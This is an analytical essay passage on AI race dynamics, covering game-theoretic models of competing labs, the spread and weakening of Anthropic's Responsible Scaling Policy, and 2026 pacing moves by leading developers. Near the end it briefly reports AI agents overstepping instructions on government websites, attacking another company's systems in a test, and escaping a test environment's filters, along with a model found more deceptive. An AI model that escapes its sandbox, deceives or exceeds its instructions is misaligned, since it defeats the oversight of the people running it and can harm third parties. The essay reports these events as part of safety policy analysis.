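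Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas with e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
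| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

Adding a third team usually raises the risk. It makes no difference when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and skill matters so much that they all choose complete safety anyway. It lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

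Frontier developers in 2026 are closest to the bottom row, at least for released models, because anyone can compare those models on benchmarks. In that row, a third team raises the risk at either value of μ. But the percentages depend entirely on invented inputs, so the model supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Where the newcomer ends up

The formula averages over newcomers of every strength, but the effect of any one newcomer depends on its capability relative to the others. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, with e still at 0.5 and everyone's capability known. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. A newcomer with a capability of 0.4 changes nothing. One at 0.7 cuts the gap to 0.1 and doubles the risk to 80 percent. One at 1.2 becomes the leader, with a gap of 0.4, and the risk falls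 to 20 percent.

In this model, a lab does the most harm when it is level with the leader or just behind. A safety-minded lab that needs frontier models for its research, and customers to pay for them, is likely to end up there, as Anthropic has. A lab that stayed a year behind would put less pressure on the leaders but also have less influence over them.

Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, but their reasoning extends to a newcomer that hardly minds losing. If the newcomer at 0.7 has an enmity of 0.1, it won't undercut even a completely safe leader. The old runner-up still limits the leader's safety, so the risk stays at 40 percent. This holds only if the leader believes the newcomer cares so little about losing, which is hard to believe of a company whose investors expect it to win.

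Making winning less valuable can reduce everyone's enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which firms promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose firms pledge half of those profits and consider money going to those good causes only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With three teams and μ = 1, the risk drops from 53 percent to 34 percent, which is lower than the 42 percent for two teams without a pledge. However, the proposed contract takes effect only if every competitor signs. An entrant could offset the danger it adds by getting such a deal signed, if the others wouldn't have signed one otherwise.

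### Cautious entrants and divided resources

In a more recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) split their budgets between speed and safety. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its budget on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

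That result applies to an industry that splits a fixed pool of resources. It fits the skills Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI better than the new money they raised. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can make a race with few firms safer, because the firms can put more into safety as well as capability.

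The same model also offers some support for building. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more careful. The paper's abstract limits such benefits to "some environments", and neither case quite matches a safety-minded startup. The first requires rivals to believe the commitment, and the government project doesn't depend on sales for its funding. A startup with cautious founders but ordinary investors can promise to go slowly, but its rivals must judge whether it can afford to keep that promise.

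Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition may also lead some firms to delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. But when being first brings large advantages, firms release too early, and similar technologies make this more likely. The frontier labs copy one another's methods and sell much the same products, so releasing too early seems the more likely problem for them.

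### Two firms that can change speed

In the models described so far, no competitor can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing assumes that companies can. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves voluntarily.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm exceeds the threshold, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own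 capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They summarize the danger of racing as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the actual risk. There are three possibilities:

- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
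- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

An example shows why the middle range is troubling. Suppose the firms discount future profit at a rate of 0.2 a year (the paper's r, which is unrelated to replaceability). Suppose also that α − β is 0.1, g is 0.4, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and pace forever, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 6.25 times its current yearly profit. If both race, they are worth 1/(0.1 + hazard) times that profit. The two values are equal when the hazard is 0.06.

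This calculation compares what the firms earn when both do the same thing, so it doesn't predict what they will do. The break-even point equals the lower cutoff, above which pacing becomes possible. But racing remains an equilibrium up to the higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, that cutoff is 0.18. At a hazard of 0.1, racing is worth only 5 times current profit to each firm, a fifth less than if both paced. Yet neither would slow down alone, because it would lose its position while its rival kept racing.

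A safety-minded entrant could affect this in two ways. The first is by speeding up safety research. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.12. At a hazard of 0.05, where only racing was possible before, pacing also becomes possible. Besides making its rivals' models safer, the lab's research would then change how those rivals behave, a benefit that the term s doesn't capture. But the lab's own capability work could cancel the gain if it carries the frontier further past the threshold.

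The other is to be open about what it has built. Labs often have internal models that outsiders can't see. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the same example, pacing survives a delay of up to about 2.3 years at a hazard of 0.1, but only about six months at 0.07. Above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a company could shorten the delay, so the permanent access that Anthropic has promised independent evaluators could help sustain pacing as well as find faults in its models.

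### Trusting one more rival

In another paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can stop but can't start again. They begin with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. In their model, the race ends at a definite point if firms see at once when a rival stops and all know the others are rational. A footnote extends this result to more than two firms. A firm that stops knows that the others will see it and can follow, and the last one left has no reason to continue alone.

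The result weakens when firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions, or when they distrust each other because each suspects its rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

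Each additional competitor is another company that the others have to trust to stop. Suppose a firm thinks each of its rivals has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping when the others do. The chance that everyone stops is then 80 percent with one rival and 64 percent with two. Even a newcomer more reliable than any existing firm would lower that chance unless the others were certain it would stop. It could raise the chance only by making the existing firms more trustworthy, for example by persuading them to accept inspection.

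### Whether a shared catastrophe restrains anyone

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* concludes that a higher hazard makes pacing easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes the opposite. Tan describes a "suicide region", the conditions in which competitors deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

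A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a successful AI is worth 100 to the firm that deploys it first and nothing to the other firm. Any deployment has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe instead, in which each firm loses D. A firm that deploys first expects 70 − 0.3D. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −0.3D. Going first is better by 70 however large D is, because the firm faces the same expected loss from catastrophe either way. Tan adds that smaller disasters, which might serve as warnings, wouldn't stop the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

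The disagreement comes from what a firm expects its rival to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the rival slows down when the firm does, and the firm survives to earn more. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, so waiting protects nobody. Tan contrasts this conclusion with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can hold if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. That model covers decisions made before a race begins. If both results are right, a careful newcomer had a better chance of preventing a race than it now has of stopping one.

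The cancellation also depends on the two firms being equally dangerous. Suppose the rival's AI has only a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The firm with the 30 percent risk then gains 70 − 0.2D by going first, so it should wait if D is more than 350. Labs can therefore have a reason to let a rival win if they believe it is much safer.

The safer lab has the opposite incentive. By going first it gains 90 + 0.2D, so the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to hurry. This reasoning is close to the case for building, and it is dangerous if several labs each believe they are the careful one, because their fear of catastrophe would then make them all race harder.

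*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which is mainly about countries, rejects the assumption that a rival's choice is fixed. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In the paper's illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. They also argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that cooperation or deterrence can make it less likely. Applied to companies, this means founders can't treat their rivals' plans as fixed, because their own decision helps shape those plans.

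### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each acting for a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

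The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But a setback could wipe out the winner's earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

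The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, with a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of −0.03. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference of 0.34 from the 60 percent group and 0.32 from the 90 percent group. A separate test of participants' taste for risk didn't predict their choices either.

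The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing those results. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were risky from the start.

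The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate is reversed, with a larger lead associated with more risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models countries racing for risky technologies, likewise finds that the country behind doesn't always gamble. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind isn't very capable, it waits until it catches up before using the technology.

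Every game in the experiment had two players, so it can't show what adding a third would do. The risk also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. People seem to respond to what their opponent has just done, which is the result most relevant to a safety-minded lab. A better test would add a third player told to choose Safe every time and measure whether the other two took fewer risks.

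### What the models leave out

Most of these models have no player that values safety for its own sake. Armstrong and colleagues' teams avoid disaster because they get nothing if it happens, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid it because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also counted the losses to society. But founders who count those losses can still work for investors who don't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Caring about other people deals with the second, but a company that needs to raise billions of dollars still has to compete for the prize.

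The models also don't represent the process of a third firm joining a race between two others. Armstrong and colleagues compare a race of two with a race of three, but a real newcomer hires people away from the first two and may show investors that there is room for a fourth. None of the models includes a competitor's influence on the law. A lab that helped bring about an enforceable limit on everyone could do far more good by doing so than it did harm by entering. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. If that is right, an entrant can sincerely support binding rules even while it races.

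### How to tell whether an entrant calms or inflames a race

A newcomer is most likely to intensify a race when it comes close to the leader, keeps its best models secret and proves that a new kind of product makes money, as Claude Code did. It is more likely to ease the race if rivals can see what it has built, believe it would stop when they did, and wouldn't mind much if it won. A lab can have both effects, for example by publishing safety research that makes pacing easier while selling a coding agent that makes its rivals hurry.

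So far there is little sign that a safety-minded developer slows the race. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that year. But this was a weak test, because restraint can only slow rivals who know about it and expect it to last. A public, verifiable delay would give better evidence, especially if rivals with models ready to release also waited.

Internal company records would be better evidence of a newcomer's effect than release dates, which also depend on chips and on how training goes. If rivals shortened the time between finishing a model and releasing it whenever the newcomer was about to launch, that would suggest the newcomer was intensifying the race. Emails or board papers citing the newcomer as the reason for a shorter safety test would be stronger evidence. If they cited the newcomer's openness as a reason to wait, that would count in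 its favor.

Researchers could also compare products the newcomer sells with products it doesn't. Suppose rivals' testing times fell by half for coding agents, where the newcomer competed, but by only a tenth for video generators, where it didn't. The difference would be a rough estimate of the newcomer's effect on rivals' caution, as long as nothing else had made coding agents more competitive at the same time.

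## How far a leading developer sets the industry's norms

A new lab can make its rivals hurry, but it can also set norms that make them more careful. In the formula, n is the risk that a lab removes by setting norms. A lab sets a norm only if its rivals would have acted differently without it. If Google adopts a practice the year after Anthropic does, Google might have adopted it anyway.

Labs can also behave alike because they are responding to the same event. After an alarming accident or a request from a government, every lab may tighten its rules, and the first to do so will look like a leader. A rival can copy the wording of a policy without changing how it trains or releases models.

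Suppose, with invented numbers, that eleven companies publish a safety policy after a leader does and have had it for 18 months on average, a total of 16.5 company-years. Without the leader, eight of them would have published one and had it for a year, a total of 8 company-years. The leader is responsible for the other 8.5, about half of the total. If the policy changes what a company does only half the time, the figure falls to 4.25. To get n, we would still have to estimate how much risk the changed conduct removes.

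### How a practice can spread

Labs can imitate one another. When one publishes a safety method or the text of a policy, the others can copy it instead of developing their own. This works best for practices that take few resources or improve the product. A rival has less reason to copy a safeguard that annoys customers or uses much of its computing power.

Competition for staff and customers can make a burdensome practice worth copying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries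 that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his account.

A company that publishes a commitment risks embarrassment if it fails to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's RSP, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim of such policies was to make a company work hard to have a safeguard ready in time once it had called that safeguard necessary. He also expects companies to be embarrassed by comparison with each other. If several publish reports on the risks of their models, outsiders can compare the reports, and a company with a poor one will feel pressure to improve it.

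Finally, lawmakers can require every company to do what one already does. Karnofsky has found that officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they more readily require what developers already do. A law can bind companies that care about neither safety nor their reputation, and it stays in force even if the leading developer changes its mind about the practice.

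### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, committing to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, notes that the RSP was the first framework of its kind published by a company and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

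Anthropic did not develop the idea alone. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to design such policies and pitch them. He did not join Anthropic full-time until January 2025. If Anthropic had not existed, METR might have persuaded another developer to go first. Similar wording in two companies' policies is also weak evidence that one copied the other, because both may have taken it from METR.

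Governments asked for such policies too. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks.

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, so the Seoul promise can't explain it, although the earlier British request might. Google DeepMind published its own only days before the Seoul summit, and most of the others came later. But by then governments were asking for a kind of policy that already existed, partly because Anthropic had adopted one. Anthropic probably led companies to publish frameworks sooner and helped shape them, but many of the 11 companies would probably have published something similar eventually without it.

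It is harder to tell how much the frameworks changed what companies do. Karnofsky's best example from Anthropic is its defense against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. To stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had to build classifiers (programs that screen what goes in and out of the model), run them cheaply, handle complaints from customers blocked by mistake, and get partners to use them. This took work from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed it without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that the result was worth the effort. He calls the RSP's effect on security mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, but it may also have drawn attention away from less glamorous protections.

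The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI thought its coming model Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's framework (刘 [Liu], 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). This possibility triggered stricter security requirements inside the company and contributed to its decision to slow training in August 2026.

But Anthropic and OpenAI are a poor guide to the other ten companies. A framework is little burden to a company until one of its models comes near a threshold, and these two were among the first to reach that point.

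### Dropping the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of the RSP, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Some safeguards that the old policy presented as Anthropic's own commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and promised not to go below them for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

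Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He gives four main reasons:

- A pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity.
- The next set of safeguards was out of reach. Protecting models against the best-funded state attackers would have meant pausing for perhaps years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect was similar. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.
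- The promise distorted the company's judgment of its own models. Declaring that one had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so people felt great pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure.
- A pause might not have alarmed anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects long periods of such uncertainty, in which a company that stopped would seem to be crying wolf.

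Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Employees had described the RSP as binding, and some people say they chose jobs partly because of it. Critics also argue that a commitment means little if the company can remove it whenever it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky replies that the RSP always allowed revisions and that nobody should have treated the first version as final. He accepts that it was easy to mistake the RSP for a firm promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

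The older texts partly support both sides. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic said it would press the US government to act. So by 2026 the promise had been conditional for some time. But Anthropic removed the promise without saying that either condition had been met, rather than using an exception that readers already knew about.

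Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they already doubted that it would keep that promise. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a commitment it wouldn't keep. They also value what Anthropic added, especially reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If the underlying problem is that no company can slow down alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for laws than it has.

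### Whether other companies followed Anthropic down

A leading developer can also lower the industry's standards. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modeled their frameworks on the RSP will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new reports. Karnofsky hopes other companies will make similar changes. He thinks little would be lost if they dropped promises to pause, because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier developer stop for long on its own.

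Other companies had started to qualify their promises before version 3. Anthropic broadened its own exit clause in October 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may have weakened the norm, but METR had recommended a clause of this general kind in 2023, so Anthropic's influence is uncertain here, as it is with the spread of the frameworks themselves. After version 3 came out, OpenAI still tightened security for Astra in August under its framework. One event at one company can't show what the rest did, but it is evidence against a general collapse.

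Version 3 may do more harm by changing which company has to move first. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If two labs both follow the old rule, they start with strong safeguards and neither has a reason to relax them. If both follow the new rule, they start with weak safeguards and each waits for the other to strengthen them, even if they care about safety just as much.

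Anthropic partly makes up for this by also promising to make a serious effort to match any competitor that adopts a more effective safeguard at a similar cost. Other companies can therefore set norms for Anthropic, as long as one of them acts first.

### What this does to k

The history of the RSP shows that k, the chance that a lab keeps its commitments, depends heavily on how burdensome they are. Anthropic built the classifiers and kept them, but it withdrew its promise to pause without ever having had to act on it. It is therefore reasonable to expect the company to keep its existing protections, but that is no reason to believe it would pause for a year.

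It also shows that k and n are connected. Anthropic said some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Both terms rise if rivals follow its example, because it then loses less by keeping its word, and fall if they don't. Anyone who estimates that a company has weak influence over rivals but is likely to keep promises that put it at a disadvantage needs some explanation of why it would accept falling behind.

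The change in Anthropic's promise had practical consequences within nine months. In November 2026 the company reached one of version 3's thresholds, for AI that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It said so in an amended stock-market filing, based on what it expected from future models. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Under the old policy, the equivalent threshold seemed to call for security against state attackers, or a pause until the company had it. Version 3 requires Anthropic to pursue the goals in its published safety roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments.

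### Who can make Anthropic keep its word

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it described a structure meant to protect its leaders from shareholders. Fortune reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing control. They lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

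This structure raises k if impatient shareholders are the main threat to Anthropic's promises, because public investors can't vote to cancel a delay or replace a cautious board. But Anthropic's own leaders weakened the RSP nine months before the company's shares began trading, because they feared falling behind. The structure doesn't reduce that fear, and it gives outsiders no way to hold the founders to a promise they want to drop.

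The trust could still act as an internal check, though its effectiveness depends on whether the trustees ever refuse approval. Under version 3, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic decides to proceed with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk other companies already create. That is the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

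### Pacing: who stopped, and when

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) called for the whole industry to pace itself. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but Amodei also wanted companies to agree on common standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would help them do so and would also seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

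When Anthropic's CEO called for slower AI development, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, supported the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace in nine hours.

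But the idea was already widespread. In July, a group of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The same month, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei says two things convinced him, this attack and the growing speed at which AI was helping to build its successors, but his rivals had seen both.

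OpenAI also stopped some of its training before Amodei asked anyone to slow down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. According to Liu, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It then resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring such training much more closely, and estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI did this while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

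OpenAI paused training again on September 25, two weeks after the essay. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026) reported that on September 20 another agent had found a gap in the filters of its closed test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company said it would not restart that training run, even though the model's reward system already penalized such escapes.

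Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones in tests and more inclined to overstep its instructions to complete a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

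OpenAI's own accidents and test results are enough to explain all three of its decisions. Amodei's essay may have made the later ones easier, because a company risks less by stopping when its main rivals have just said in public that everyone should slow down. To show this, we would need evidence from inside OpenAI, such as a record of executives citing Anthropic's position when they decided. The dates alone fit better with OpenAI influencing Anthropic, since OpenAI halted training in the summer and Anthropic announced its own delay in November.

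OpenAI shelved one model but kept competing, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two leading models. Google had also released a much stronger model by October. It may have trained that model before Hassabis endorsed the call, so the release doesn't prove he was insincere, but it isn't evidence that Google slowed down either.

The clearest step the companies took together came through the government. At the end of September, the leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Amodei says advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Google, SpaceX and four other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. That would be a change in conduct, but Anthropic would share the credit with the White House.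 The administration had not adopted the rest of Amodei's plan, and Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that pretraining would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough. The company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. It was not responding to an accident.

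Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this wait as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

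Amodei calls a six-week delay in pretraining very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the model used by his group, the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits.

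The waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that a two-week wait after every advance would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are all uncertain, but they suggest that the less noticed of the two measures matters more.

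The delay is better evidence about k than anything in the RSP. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, although no rule or accident forced it to. A company can evidently act with more restraint than it is willing to promise. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, and six weeks is much shorter than the pause people once thought it had promised.

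The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change has many causes, and buyers may have liked other news or thought the delay too short to matter. Still, if other executives conclude that investors do not mind a short delay for safety, they may be more willing to try one.

The delay is a clearer test of norm-setting than the September essay because Anthropic wasn't reacting to an accident that its rivals had also seen. If Google or OpenAI now postponed a run without an accident of its own, or adopted a similar waiting period, Anthropic's influence would be the natural explanation. As of December 5, both companies had had less than a week to respond.

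### A good idea, a place at the frontier, or the lead

Amodei holds that a race to the top, in which companies push each other toward safer practices, works best for the company in front because it has more influence over the others. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the method still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz uses these admissions to argue against taking the lead, since a leader draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward safer practices. If a company can also encourage safer practices from second place or a tie, he argues, leading isn't worth the acceleration it causes, especially for someone who thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

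The history of the frameworks supports Mowshowitz on this point. When Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, but other companies still adopted similar policies, so being near the frontier was enough for Anthropic to influence them.

The formula can express the value of leading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab level with its rivals removes 0.7 points of risk through norm-setting if it keeps its commitments, and that a leader would remove 1.0. With an even chance that the lab keeps them, taking the lead removes an expected 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points more. The lead is worth seeking only if gaining it adds less than 0.15 points of risk by speeding up progress and making rivals hurry more.

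Some kinds of influence require building frontier models. A company without them can't show that a frontier developer can work with embedded evaluators, or that classifiers can screen millions of conversations without driving customers away. Rivals take such evidence more seriously when it comes from a company with as much to lose as they have. A company without advanced models also can't slow the race by delaying one.

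METR's part in the frameworks shows that a good idea can come from outside the developers, but it still needs a developer willing to try it. In 2023 that may have been a strong reason to want a company like Anthropic. By 2026 more than a thousand people across several companies had signed a statement on pacing, and OpenAI had halted its own training twice. An outsider with a good proposal can now take it to more than one developer, which lowers the share of n that depends on Anthropic.

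## Whether regulation can work without insiders' expertise

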